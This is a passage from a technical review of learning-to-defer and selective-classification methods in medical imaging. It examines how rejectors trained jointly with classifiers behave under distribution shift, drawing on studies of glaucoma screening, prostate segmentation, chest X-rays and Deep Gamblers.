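A rejector can lower its loss by using any feature that correlates with difficulty in the training data, even if the feature doesn't make cases difficult. Suppose a hospital uses a portable camera mainly for frail patients, whose photographs are often hard to read. Of 1,000 training photographs, 200 are hard, and the portable camera was used for 160 of the hard ones and 80 of the easy ones. A rejector that defers everything from this camera catches 80% of the hard photographs with only 240 deferrals. If the hospital later uses the portable camera for everyone, the same rule defers every photograph, and if the hospital retires the camera, the rule defers none and leaves all the hard photographs to the classifier.

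A rejector can also use the predicted class as a shortcut, as in the earlier example of one that defers every predicted positive. Wundram and Baumgartner observed this shortcut under shift in their two-stage system, which deferred mostly positives on corrupted photographs. But it also did so on the original photographs, and they did not report the pattern for their jointly trained system. The shortcut is therefore a plausible risk for joint training, but it has not been demonstrated directly.

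Wundram and Baumgartner argue that uncertainty scores avoid such shortcuts because a model has no information during training about how its uncertainty will be used. That rules out a shortcut learned from the deferral loss, but an uncertainty score can still vary with the class for other reasons, as the confidence baseline did in Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray study.

A rule can also fail on new cases from the same source. Charusaie and Samadi show that systems trained under requirements such as fairness or a limit on deferrals do not necessarily generalise to unseen data.

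### Estimates that are wrong about who is right

An error in either of the two probabilities that the deferral rule compares can misroute a case, but poor calibration does so only where it reverses the comparison. In Verma and Nalisnick's simulation, the softmax system deferred every image for which it put the expert's chance of being correct above 100%. An estimate that high means that "defer" received more than half of the total probability, so no label could beat it. Some of those deferrals may still have been correct. If the expert is always right and the classifier can only guess between two labels, the ideal share is exactly one half for "defer" and a quarter for each label. Even a slight overestimate of the "defer" share then puts the expert's chance above 100% without changing the decision.

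Good calibration on the old data offers limited protection when the data change, because calibration is an average over the inputs. Suppose that for every photograph, a rejector gives the doctor an 80% chance of being right, when the doctor is actually right on 90% of sharp photographs and 60% of hazy ones. If two thirds are sharp, the doctor is right 80% of the time overall and the estimate is perfectly calibrated. Compared with using a classifier that is right on 75% of either kind, deferring every case to the doctor raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. If two thirds are hazy, the doctor is right on only 70%, and deferring every case lowers accuracy by 5 points, although neither the doctor nor the rejector has changed.

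The one-vs-all variant does not prevent this kind of error either. Recalibration could help, but Verma and Nalisnick know of no general way to apply the standard methods to the softmax version, and correcting for a shift would require expert answers on the new data. They measured calibration only in-distribution, so the claim that it would worsen after a shift and cause more misrouting is again an inference.

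### The case for specialisation

None of these arguments shows that separate training would do better. A limited classifier can gain from joint training by concentrating on the cases it will handle itself, as in Mozannar and Sontag's toy example. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can abstain, adds that a learner that can identify the training examples it will reject can leave them out, which keeps outliers from distorting the rest of the model.

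Mozannar and colleagues built artificial problems to test how well different methods find such a division of labour. The expert was perfect on one side of a flat boundary, and a linear classifier could separate the labels perfectly on the other side. Their loss brought the error close to zero, which none of the earlier methods did, whether they trained the two parts together or separately. In a noisier version with 1,000 examples, the lowest possible error was 7.5%. Their loss reached 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for Mozannar and Sontag's, the best of the earlier methods. The advantage was smaller in more realistic tests. With a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.8 percentage points over the second-best method, and on real datasets the new loss was competitive with the best alternative.

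Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, give a theoretical reason to expect smaller gains from more flexible classifiers. They compared the best jointly trained pair with a staged pair, in which the classifier first minimises its own average error. For the data and expert that make the difference in system error, $\Delta$, as large as possible,

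$$\frac{1}{d_h+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d_r}{d_h}.$$

Here $d_h$ and $d_r$ are the VC dimensions of the classifier and rejector families. The VC dimension is the largest number of points a family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, so joint training can save at least 25 percentage points on some problem. For linear classifiers with 30 features it is 31, and the guaranteed saving drops to about 3 points. When $d_h$ is much larger than $d_r$, the upper limit on the saving is also close to zero.

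A learned rejector can also be useful without joint training. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies models that pass cases on to other models and finds that confidence thresholds fall short when the second model is a specialist or the labels are noisy. It leaves unfamiliar inputs to future work.

The benefit of specialisation depends on the mix of inputs. A classifier that can represent the true relation between inputs and labels has no need to trade one kind of case against another. A limited classifier has to make errors somewhere, and the best place for them depends on how common each kind of case is. Suppose there are two kinds, with these accuracies:

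| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained jointly, specialised in A | 98% | 55% |
| Classifier trained alone | 85% | 85% |
| Doctor | 75% | 95% |

Both systems should keep A cases and defer B cases. If 70 of every 100 cases are A and the routing is perfect, the joint system gets 97.1% right and the separately trained one gets 88%. The joint system would stay slightly ahead even if both rejectors wrongly kept all 30 B cases, because it is so much better on the more common A cases.

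If the mix reverses, so that 70 of every 100 cases are B, the joint system's lead with perfect routing shrinks from 9.1 points to 3.9. Each B case that both systems wrongly keep reduces that lead by 0.3 points, so the joint system falls behind once they keep more than 13 of the 70. It would also fall behind if the doctor had time for only 30 cases, even if the rejector recognised every B case, because 40 of them would have to stay with a classifier that is right on barely half.

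## Glaucoma screening with corrupted images and a new camera

The glaucoma study by Wundram and Baumgartner comes closest to testing jointly trained deferral on changed data. They trained two systems with learned rejectors and five that threshold an uncertainty score, then tested all seven on clean, noisy and blurred photographs. They also tested the classifiers on photographs from a camera not used for the training data. They expected the uncertainty scores to work better on the changed data, because a learned rejector depends on patterns specific to its training data.

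### Seven ways to choose what to defer

The AIROGS dataset contains 101,442 photographs, of which about 3% show glaucoma. Wundram and Baumgartner set aside a tenth for testing, or about 10,100 photographs, roughly 300 of which show glaucoma. Every method used ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network.

Only one of the seven systems trains its classifier and rejector together, using the one-stage loss from Mao, Mohri and Zhong's 2024 paper. The other learned system follows a two-stage method from *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022). Neither system had a doctor's answers in its training data.

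The simplest uncertainty method takes the network's probability of glaucoma, $s$, and computes $1-2\,|s-0.5|$. This score is 1 when the network is undecided and 0 when it is certain either way. The other four methods make ten predictions for each photograph and use their variance as the score:

- An ensemble gets one prediction from each of ten networks.
- SWAG records how one network's weights vary during training, fits a bell-shaped distribution to them and draws ten sets of weights.
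- A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over its weights directly.
- Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs one network ten times, each time switching off a random fifth of the features that feed the last layer.

Wundram and Baumgartner covered a range of deferral rates by training ten models for each learned method, each with a different penalty for deferring, and by moving the threshold in 200 steps for the uncertainty methods. They plotted balanced accuracy on the kept photographs against the deferral rate on the same test images. The curves compare methods at equal deferral rates, but they don't show the results a clinic would get if it fixed its settings before the images changed.

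The comparison may also slightly favour the uncertainty methods. Wundram and Baumgartner selected the models for those methods by how well they detected glaucoma while correctly identifying at least 90% of healthy eyes, but selected the learned systems by lowest loss. With so few diseased eyes, balanced accuracy depends heavily on detecting glaucoma.

### Faults on clean photographs

Without deferral, the one-stage system recognised 64.3% of diseased eyes and 85.0% of healthy ones, while the two-stage system recognised 44.2% and 98.1%. The two-stage system's imbalance is surprising because Wundram and Baumgartner showed the networks diseased and healthy eyes equally often during training, so each diseased eye appeared about 30 times as often as each healthy one. The networks may have memorised these repeated photographs instead of learning what glaucoma looks like. If so, they made few mistakes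 on them in training, and a rejector trained on the same photographs would have had few missed cases to learn from.

At low deferral rates, both learned systems deferred photographs they would have got wrong. Deferral then got worse from a rate of about 15% in one system and 40% in the other. From the paper's wording, the 15% figure appears to be for the one-stage system. The rejector may not be the cause of that system's decline, because the classifier also changes from one deferral rate to the next. Running each classifier on every photograph, including the deferred ones, would separate the two causes, but Wundram and Baumgartner report no such check.

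In both systems, small changes in the deferral cost also caused large changes in the deferral rate, and Wundram and Baumgartner had trouble finding any costs that gave high rates.

The two-stage system also took the shortcut described earlier. On both clean and corrupted photographs, it deferred a larger share of diseased eyes than of healthy ones, whether or not it classified the diseased eyes well. At a 40% deferral rate, most of the deferred photographs still showed healthy eyes, because the system deferred about 4,060 photographs and the test set contains only about 300 diseased eyes.

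On clean photographs, deferring more cases raised balanced accuracy, as intended, when uncertainty was measured with the simple score, SWAG or the Bayesian network. With MC dropout, balanced accuracy fell steadily as the system deferred more. Thresholds were also hard to set for the uncertainty methods, because most scores lay close to zero and a small change in the threshold sometimes made a system defer everything. For the Bayesian network, useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

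### What noise and blur changed

Wundram and Baumgartner added five levels of random noise and, separately, five levels of blur to the test photographs. Deferral behaved similarly at every level. Blur had little effect, and most methods performed much as they had on clean images. One reason may be that AIROGS already contains many imperfect photographs. Wundram and Baumgartner decided against adding realistic defects because the training data already contained most of those that occur naturally.

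Noise did more damage. The two-stage system's balanced accuracy fell steadily as the deferral rate increased, whereas on clean photographs it rose at first. The clearest change in the one-stage system was that its deferral rate became even more sensitive to the cost and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

The system whose classifier and rejector were trained separately therefore failed worst under shift in this study. Wundram and Baumgartner conclude that learned deferral in general struggles on unfamiliar data, but their evidence that this applies to joint training is mainly its unstable deferral rate.

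Among the uncertainty methods, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as intended under noise. The simple score had worked on clean photographs but failed on noisy ones. SWAG gave the best results overall and MC dropout the worst. The choice of uncertainty score therefore mattered at least as much as whether deferral was learned.

### What a falling curve proves

Wundram and Baumgartner infer from the two-stage system's falling curve that it consistently deferred photographs it had classified correctly and kept those it had misclassified. Their published accuracies can be used to check this inference, at least for clean photographs.

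The two-stage classifier detects about 133 of roughly 300 diseased eyes and misses about 167. It also raises about 187 false alarms among some 9,840 healthy eyes, making roughly 350 errors in total. At a 40% deferral rate, more than 90% of the deferred photographs must therefore be ones it classified correctly, however good the rejector is. To be useful, a rejector only has to defer errors more often than random deferral would.

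Balanced accuracy cannot show whether it does, because the score depends almost entirely on the diseased eyes. The classifier is right on 98.1% of healthy eyes, so at deferral rates up to 40%, those eyes can raise or lower balanced accuracy by only about one point.

Suppose the system defers 10% of the photographs, including 150 of diseased eyes, which is half of all the diseased eyes. Without deferral, it would have recognised disease in 90 of those 150 and missed it in 60. The table compares this invented case with random deferral, assuming that the doctor reads every deferred photograph correctly.

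| | No deferral | Random 10% | Skewed 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes deferred | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| Accuracy on kept diseased eyes | 44% | 44% | 29% |
| Balanced accuracy on kept photographs | 71% | 71% | 63% |
| Diseased eyes found by system and doctor | 133 | 150 | 193 |

The skewed system's balanced accuracy drops by eight points, but it finds 43 more diseased eyes than random deferral does with the same amount of the doctor's time. Wundram and Baumgartner's inference is correct within the diseased class, where the rejector defers eyes that the classifier handles better than average. But as in the earlier example of the 64 deferred positives, only the counts for each class could show whether the system as a whole misroutes more cases than random deferral would.

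The skew may still make the system less useful. A screening programme normally sends anyone with a positive result to a doctor, so deferring eyes that the classifier has labelled as glaucoma changes little for those patients.

### A camera the systems had never seen

To test a real shift, Wundram and Baumgartner used images from Chákṣu, a separate collection of eye photographs, taken with a device that does not appear in AIROGS. The table gives the AUC (the AU-ROC described earlier) and the share of each class that the classifiers labelled correctly.

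| Method | AUC, AIROGS | AUC, Chákṣu | Diseased eyes recognised, Chákṣu | Healthy eyes recognised, Chákṣu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | 0.836 | 0.567 | 58.3% | 51.3% |
| Two-stage | 0.818 | 0.569 | 0% | 99.1% |
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 0.532 | 4.2% | 97.4% |
| Simple score | 0.810 | 0.411 | 4.2% | 84.6% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 0.583 | 70.8% | 21.4% |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 0.606 | 16.7% | 91.5% |
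| MC dropout | 0.827 | 0.575 | 29.2% | 81.2% |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The one-stage system labelled about half of the photographs as glaucoma whether or not the eye was diseased. The two-stage system missed every diseased eye. SWAG, the best method under noise, classified almost four out of five healthy eyes as diseased.

The test set seems to have been small, since every percentage in the table fits a set of 24 diseased and 117 healthy eyes. With those numbers, the one-stage system's AUC has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the ranking of the methods means little. The drop from AIROGS is much too large to be due to chance, but the camera may not be the only cause, because the patients and the labelling could also differ.

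Wundram and Baumgartner did not examine deferral on these photographs, arguing that it would be meaningless when no classifier performed acceptably. This is reasonable for their own measure, because if a classifier's predictions are no better than chance on every photograph, deferring some photographs cannot raise its accuracy on the rest.

However, the deferral rate would have been informative, and the experiment omits it where a clinic would most need deferral. The networks had trained on equal numbers of diseased and healthy eyes, so a system that cannot tell the two apart in a photograph should put the chance of glaucoma near 50% and defer at any sensible setting. A sound rejector, set on AIROGS and left unchanged, should therefore have passed nearly all the Chákṣu photographs to the doctor. A system that kept them would have been presenting guesses to patients as diagnoses.

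Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge that they tested only two learned methods, and only on one dataset apart from this check.

### The two-stage method's earlier record

The two-stage method had looked much better in its original test, which used new patients from the same sources as the training data. Liu and colleagues compared it with plain learning to defer, which trains a single network with Mozannar and Sontag's loss and a constant cost. They matched the two methods on F1, a score that combines the share of a class's cases that a system finds with the share of its calls for that class that are right.

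| Diagnosis | F1 on kept cases | Deferred, plain | Deferred, two-stage | Diseased cases recognised, plain | Diseased cases recognised, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, from hospital notes | 0.88 | 55% | 38% | 70% | 94% |
| Any other illness, from claims data | 0.82 | 54% | 49% | 79% | 76% |
| Fluid around the lung, from X-rays | 0.96 | 69% | 36% | 97% | 98% |
| Collapsed lung, from X-rays | 0.84 | 75% | 51% | 42% | 85% |

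The last two columns cover only the cases that the systems kept. A system that recognises 42% of collapsed lungs cannot have an F1 above 0.59 for that class, so the reported 0.84 must measure something else. The published accuracies are consistent with it being the F1 for the healthy class. The methods are therefore less closely matched than they appear, and for collapsed lungs the comparison understates the two-stage method's advantage.

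Liu and colleagues also found plain learning to defer hard to control. On the hospital notes, its deferral rate and F1 fluctuated as they changed the weight meant to make it defer more, while those of the two-stage method rose steadily. Plain learning to defer was also stable with the much smaller network used for the claims data, and they suspect that the instability comes with larger networks. Because the instability appeared without any shift in the data, it supports the view that the one-stage system's erratic deferral in the glaucoma study was partly an existing weakness that noise made worse.

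Their figures also contain a sign of the later shortcut. For fluid around the lung, the reported accuracies imply that about 40% of the kept images showed the disease when the system deferred 70% of all images, but only about 10% did when it deferred 82%. Most of the additional deferrals were therefore diseased cases, even though the system recognised at least 97% of the diseased cases it kept. At 36% deferral there was no such skew, and about half of the kept images showed the disease.

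Uncertainty thresholding failed on both X-ray tasks. Liu and colleagues trained 50 networks and scored each case by how evenly their votes divided between the two diagnoses. All 50 agreed on every X-ray, even when they were wrong, so the score was always zero and no threshold could separate the cases. A second score, based on the networks' probabilities instead of their votes, did not help either. The two-stage method could still use small differences between the 50 probabilities because its second network received all of them as inputs. On the hospital notes, the vote-based score did almost as well as the two-stage method. To reach an F1 of at least 0.90, it deferred 51% of patients, compared with 49% for the two-stage method.

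These results do not contradict Wundram and Baumgartner's preference for uncertainty scores, because those scores reflect differences in probability even when every network votes the same way. The results do show that thresholding is not a safe default. Liu and colleagues did not test either approach on data from another source.

### Tests on images from other hospitals

No published study appears to have moved a jointly trained diagnostic system from one hospital to another and counted the cases it misrouted there. Each of the newer studies covers only part of such a test.

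*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) uses real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. With a fixed classifier and a separately trained rejector, ordinary deferral reached 92.0% accuracy, the same as the AI alone and practically the same as the radiologists' 91.9%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the rejector overfitted the small dataset. Adding the option of showing the radiologist the AI's answer raised accuracy to 97.5%. They repeated the experiment on two larger X-ray collections, but did not train a system on one collection and test it on another.

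In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) used two large chest X-ray collections but likewise evaluated each separately, with simulated clinicians. A one-stage deferral method they tested was competitive on these collections but did noticeably worse than the other deferral methods on two smaller ones, of skin photographs and mammograms. Zhang and colleagues think that combining classification and deferral in one network makes the decision too complex to learn from little data. This conflicts with Mozannar and Sontag's finding that joint training did better on small samples. It also suggests that a poor result at a new hospital could be due to too little training data as much as to the shift itself.

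A breast screening study tests a change of site but does not include an expert. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a network to pick out mammograms that no radiologist needs to read. The training repeatedly recalculates the cut-off for dismissing a case and penalises cancers that come close to it. On images from Newfoundland, the system could dismiss 19.7% of cases while still catching 98% of cancers if it had trained on images from the same programme, but only 13.0% if it had trained on American and Australian images. At a target of 95%, the difference was smaller, 21.7% compared with 19.9%. The drop is plausible, but the estimate of its size is imprecise because the Newfoundland data contain only 149 cancers. The 98% target therefore allows just two misses, and the scores of a few patients can change the result considerably.

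The closest test of joint training at new hospitals involves outlining an organ rather than diagnosing a patient. In *DeferredSeg*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a system to mark the prostate on MRI scans and decide for each pixel whether to defer to an expert. They used a single loss to train both the outlining and the deferral decision, but kept the part of the network that extracts image features fixed. They simulated the experts by adding errors to the correct outline. The scans came from four centres with different scanners and protocols, and they held out each centre in turn while training on the other three.

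Deferral improved the overlap with the correct outline at every new centre, which they read as evidence of robustness. The results look less favourable when compared with those on the usual test scans. Overlap is measured by the Dice score, which is 100% for a perfect outline, and the figures for the new centres are averages weighted by the number of patients.

| | Usual test scans | New centres |
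|---|---|---|
| Overlap, model without deferral | 86.2% | 84.3% |
| Overlap, system with one expert | 97.1% | 86.1% |
| Pixels deferred to one expert | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Overlap, system with three experts | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| Pixels deferred to three experts | 10.3% | 5.7% |

At the new centres, the model without deferral lost only about two points. The one-expert system lost eleven points, and almost all the benefit of deferral disappeared. It also deferred half as many pixels, although the images were no easier for the model. The expert alone scored 97.9% on the usual scans, and the way Tian and colleagues simulated it should not make it worse at a new centre. Most of the lost overlap therefore probably comes from pixels that the system kept and got wrong but the expert would have got right. A rejector extrapolating beyond its training data could produce this kind of misrouting.

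The comparison does not isolate the effect of changing centres, because the systems for the new centres trained on fewer patients and Tian and colleagues did not test them on unseen scans from their own training centres. But the smaller number of patients alone seems unlikely to explain the loss. When the smallest centre was held out, 45 of the 50 labelled patients remained for training, and the one-expert system still reached only 88.8%. That figure is uncertain, because the centre contributed only five test patients and errors on neighbouring pixels of one scan are far from independent.

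The three-expert system lost much less, although its deferral rate also nearly halved. Unlike the one-expert system, it was trained with a penalty that applied whenever an expert's average share of the routing probability fell below 5%. The penalty may have kept deferral high enough to correct many of the model's errors at the new centres, but Tian and colleagues did not compare versions trained with and without it at those centres.

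## Networks trained to abstain, tested on new sites and corrupted images

SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training (2019 and 2020) each train a classifier and an abstention signal together. Like the one-stage glaucoma system, they train without a doctor's answers. Tests of these networks can show whether joint training leads a system to keep cases it gets wrong, but not whether it abstains on cases that only the classifier would have got right, because that depends on the expert's answers.

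An obvious baseline for these networks is an ordinary classifier that uses its largest softmax probability as its confidence and abstains when that confidence is too low. If joint training makes a system fragile, networks trained to abstain should lose more performance than this baseline when the data change.

### Three ways to train the signal

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, describe how SelectiveNet works. One part of the network, the prediction head, outputs the label. Another, the selection head, gives each input a weight $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

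$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}+\lambda\,\bigl(\bar c-\mathbb{E}[g(x)]\bigr)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f$ the prediction head, $\bar c$ a target coverage and $\lambda$ the strength of the coverage penalty. The network can lower the first term by giving little weight to examples with a high loss. If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the average is 0.5 with equal weights but 0.1 if the last example has no weight. At a target coverage of 75%, dropping it incurs no penalty. An auxiliary head classifies every example during training, so that the shared layers also learn from the examples that the selection head discards.

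Deep Gamblers adds one output to the labels, as learning to defer does, and treats classification as a bet. A share placed on the right label is multiplied by a payoff $o$, and the share $p_\perp$ held in reserve keeps its value. The loss is

$$-\log\bigl(o\,p_y(x)+p_\perp(x)\bigr).$$

With a payoff of 1, this loss equals half the 2023 deferral loss from Mozannar and colleagues for an expert who is always right. A higher payoff discourages abstention and preserves more of the classifier's training signal. In the earlier example, with 90% in reserve and 5% on the true label, raising the payoff from 1 to 6 increases the upward push on the true label from about 0.003 to 0.2.

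Self-adaptive training also adds an abstention output, but it keeps a running average $t$ of the share the network has given to each example's recorded label. The loss is $-t\log p_y-(1-t)\log p_\perp$, where $p_y$ and $p_\perp$ are the network's probabilities for the recorded label and for abstaining. In the version Rabanser and Papernot used, each update keeps 90% of the old average. If the network keeps giving the recorded label a share of only 20%, $t$ falls from 1 to 0.48 after ten updates, and about half of the training signal favours abstaining.

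None of these losses includes an expert, so the best rule a network could learn from any of them is to abstain when the probability of the most likely label is too low. Confidence thresholding approximates the same rule. For Deep Gamblers with two labels and a payoff between 1 and 2, the ideal reserve is $o(1-\eta)/(o-1)$, capped at 1, where $o$ is the payoff and $\eta$ is the probability of the likelier label. At a payoff of 1.5, the network should reserve 60% when $\eta$ is 0.8 and everything when $\eta$ is two thirds or less. The reserve never shrinks as the label becomes less certain, so it adds no information to a perfect confidence score. A trained signal can beat softmax confidence only by approximating the ideal rule more closely.

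### A weak signal before any shift

On familiar data, a network's own abstention signal is often a worse guide to when it should abstain than its softmax confidence. Mishra and colleagues trained SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, then had each network abstain using either its own abstention signal or its softmax confidence. The table gives the error rate on kept images at 50% coverage.

| Dataset | SelectiveNet, own signal | SelectiveNet, softmax | Deep Gamblers, own signal | Deep Gamblers, softmax |
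|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 18.9% | 6.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 15.5% | 15.4% | 21.8% | 14.4% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Deep Gamblers had an error rate of 20.8% without abstaining. Using its own signal to abstain on half of the images lowered that rate by less than two percentage points.

Mishra and colleagues attribute SelectiveNet's weakness to how its selection head is trained. The head learns only from losses on training images, and a large network can classify almost all of those correctly, which leaves few hard examples to learn from. The head still selects far better than chance. At 70% coverage on ImageNet-100, SelectiveNet accepted wrong answers on 5.4% of all images, while random abstention would have accepted them on 13.9%. SelectiveNet also rejected correct answers on 15.6% of all images.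 Perfect selection would have rejected them on 10.1%, because the network made too few errors to fill the 30% of images it had to reject.

Joint training did not make the classifiers less accurate. On CIFAR-100 without abstention, both jointly trained networks had an error rate of 21.7%, slightly below the ordinary network's 22.3%. The problem was in the abstention output, and ignoring that output fixed most of it. This fix is harder to apply in learning to defer, because the "defer" output also contains the system's only estimate of how good the expert is.

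### A new hospital, new locations and corruptions

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison on changed data in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, which tested Deep Gamblers and other confidence scores on several kinds of shift. Camelyon-17 contains microscope images of tissue that may show cancer, and its shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. The iWildCam test uses photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at new locations. The BREEDS test uses broad categories the network has learned, but with subtypes it has not seen. The CIFAR-10 test uses 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths.

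The table shows the error rate on kept cases, averaged over all levels of coverage. "Softmax" means an ordinary network that uses its softmax confidence to decide which cases to keep, while Deep Gamblers uses its own reserve.

| Dataset and change | Softmax, familiar data | Deep Gamblers, familiar data | Softmax, changed data | Deep Gamblers, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon-17, new hospital | 1.0% | 0.4% | 14.3% | 21.8% |
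| iWildCam, new locations | 6.2% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 8.9% |
| BREEDS, new subtypes | 0.8% | 1.1% | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.6% | 0.5% | 9.3% | 8.9% |

Deep Gamblers did better than the ordinary softmax classifier at familiar hospitals but worse at the new one, as critics of joint training would predict. Its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 69.5%, while the softmax classifier's fell from 94.0% to 73.9%. The chance that a correct prediction received higher confidence than an incorrect one, which would be 50% with guessing, also fell from 92.6% to 65.6% for Deep Gamblers and from 89.2% to 71.2% for the softmax classifier.

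Of the 7.5-point difference in average error, 4.4 points came from Deep Gamblers' less accurate classifier and about 3 from its poorer choice of cases to abstain on. Random abstention would have left the average error at the classifier's overall error rate, which was 30.5% for Deep Gamblers and 26.1% for the ordinary network. Both abstention signals did better than that.

There is also reason to doubt that the gambler's loss caused even this much. Jaeger and colleagues tried payoffs of 2.2 and above on every dataset, but Camelyon-17 has only two labels. At a payoff of 2.2, reserving 10% returns 10%, while splitting that 10% evenly between the two labels returns 11% whichever label is right. An ideal network would therefore reserve nothing for any image. The reserves used to rank the images were by-products of imperfect training, however well they worked at the familiar hospitals.

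Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version with a payoff of 10, using softmax confidence averaged over 50 runs with dropout instead of its reserve. It did even worse at the new hospital, with an average error of 27.3%, compared with 15.1% for an ordinary network scored the same way. But the gambler's loss can hardly explain this 12-point gap, because with two labels and such a high payoff it is almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy, and it replaced cross-entropy only for the last two of five passes through the data.

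Small differences in training are a more likely cause. Jaeger and colleagues chose each method's settings on familiar data, so they trained the ordinary Camelyon-17 network in the table with dropout and the Deep Gamblers network without it. Such choices can greatly affect performance at a new hospital. Two vision transformers that they trained with ordinary losses were both almost perfect at the familiar hospitals, but at the new one their average errors were 6.3% and 30.4%. The worse one used dropout and a learning rate three times as high. Results on this dataset were so volatile that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs of the smaller networks.

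Deep Gamblers shows little sign of a special weakness under the other changes. It was already worse than softmax on familiar wildlife photographs, and its disadvantage halved at new locations. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it did slightly better than softmax, but only because its classifier was more accurate. On CIFAR-100 subtypes left out of training it did worse, averaging 37.6% compared with 23.0% for softmax. Nearly all of that gap comes from its classifier, which was 14.5 points less accurate. Without a matching result on familiar subtypes, we can't tell whether the shift caused that lower accuracy.

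Training the confidence score after the classifier was no safer. ConfidNet, which trains a separate confidence estimate for a finished classifier, had an average error of 13.2% at the new hospital, slightly better than softmax. Its error at the new wildlife locations was 14.4%, twice that of softmax, and it did equally badly at familiar locations. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they tested beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures.

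They also found that earlier studies may have underrated softmax. Computers round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the order among the most confident predictions. For a vision transformer on clean CIFAR-10 images, the chance that a correct prediction ranked above an error fell from 94.9% to 85.9% at the usual 32-bit precision. Rounding may therefore explain why a trained signal beats softmax under those conditions.

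### Skin photographs from other clinics

An earlier medical study found no benefit from the gambler's loss. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles and tested them on seven datasets, five of them from settings unlike those of the training data. Ensembles trained with the gambler's loss were about as good as standard ensembles at recognising melanoma, and about as good at selective prediction, as measured by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (P = 0.327).

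A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the methods are equal, and one of the test sets had only 100 images. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that joint training is either helpful or especially harmful on images from other clinics.

The failures that Young and colleagues did find affected both kinds of network. Judging by its validation data, a representative model should have been 90.7% accurate on photographs from a veterans' hospital, but it was right on only 77.2%. When they showed it two skin conditions absent from its training data, it was as confident in calling them melanoma as it was on real melanomas. The networks trained with the gambler's loss likewise rejected these conditions no more often than melanomas, although every diagnosis they could give was wrong.

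### What newer studies add

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, argue that a fair comparison of confidence scores must keep the classifier fixed. A new training loss changes which cases the classifier gets wrong, so scores from differently trained classifiers are judged on different errors. They mainly study scores that need no extra training, partly because an earlier comparison found that trained scores do not outperform them.

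Ordinary confidence scores can also fail badly. Liang and colleagues took a classifier that was 88.8% accurate on ImageNet and added photographs of objects outside its 1,000 classes to the test images. With softmax confidence and several other common scores, the error rate on kept images rose sharply when the classifier abstained on nearly every image. It almost reached the level without abstention, because some of the most confident predictions were wrong. Their own score, the gap between the two highest raw outputs, avoided this. The test is harsher than a change of camera because the classifier cannot label an unknown object correctly.

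Liang and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the softmax. Multiplying all raw outputs by the same positive number never changes a prediction, but it can change which of two images looks more certain. In a three-label example from Rabanser and Papernot, two images have confidences of 58% and 51%. Dividing the raw outputs by three changes these to 41% and 43%, which reverses their order. Liang and colleagues consider this sensitivity disturbing. Rabanser and Papernot think such reversals are rare, and found that rescaling the outputs hardly improved selection on CIFAR-100. With only two labels the order can't change, so the problem does not arise in screening for a single disease.

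Rabanser and Papernot also give the best recent evidence for joint training. On unshifted CIFAR-100 images, self-adaptive training ordered predictions slightly better than the softmax confidence of an ordinary network, though an ensemble of five ordinary networks did better still. As a check, they trained a second model to predict each network's mistakes. On CIFAR-100, this model predicted the ordinary network's mistakes much better than that network's own confidence did, but it had almost no advantage over self-adaptive training. On Stanford Cars, a harder dataset with 196 types of car, it had an advantage over self-adaptive training too.

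Rabanser and Papernot did not repeat this comparison on their shifted data (corrupted CIFAR-10 images and images from the new hospital in Camelyon-17). Mishra and colleagues tested only on unshifted data.

*Know When to Abstain* (2025) bases confidence scores on likelihood ratios and focuses on covariate shift, which it still describes as underexplored. The older benchmark therefore remains the main source of numbers on trained abstention under shift.

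### Referral failures on retinal photographs

Referring uncertain cases to a doctor can work well when the new images resemble the training images. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* tested a network for detecting diabetic eye disease, using photographs from the same collection as its training data. Referring the most uncertain 20% of cases raised the network's accuracy on the rest to at least 90%, compared with about 87% when the referrals were random.

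*Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (Srivastava, Patel and colleagues, 2023) trained networks for the same task on American photographs and tested them on Indian ones. The two collections differ in patients, cameras, image quality and the proportion of diseased eyes, so the change is more than a covariate shift. The basic model was an ordinary classifier that referred the photographs whose predictions had the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels.

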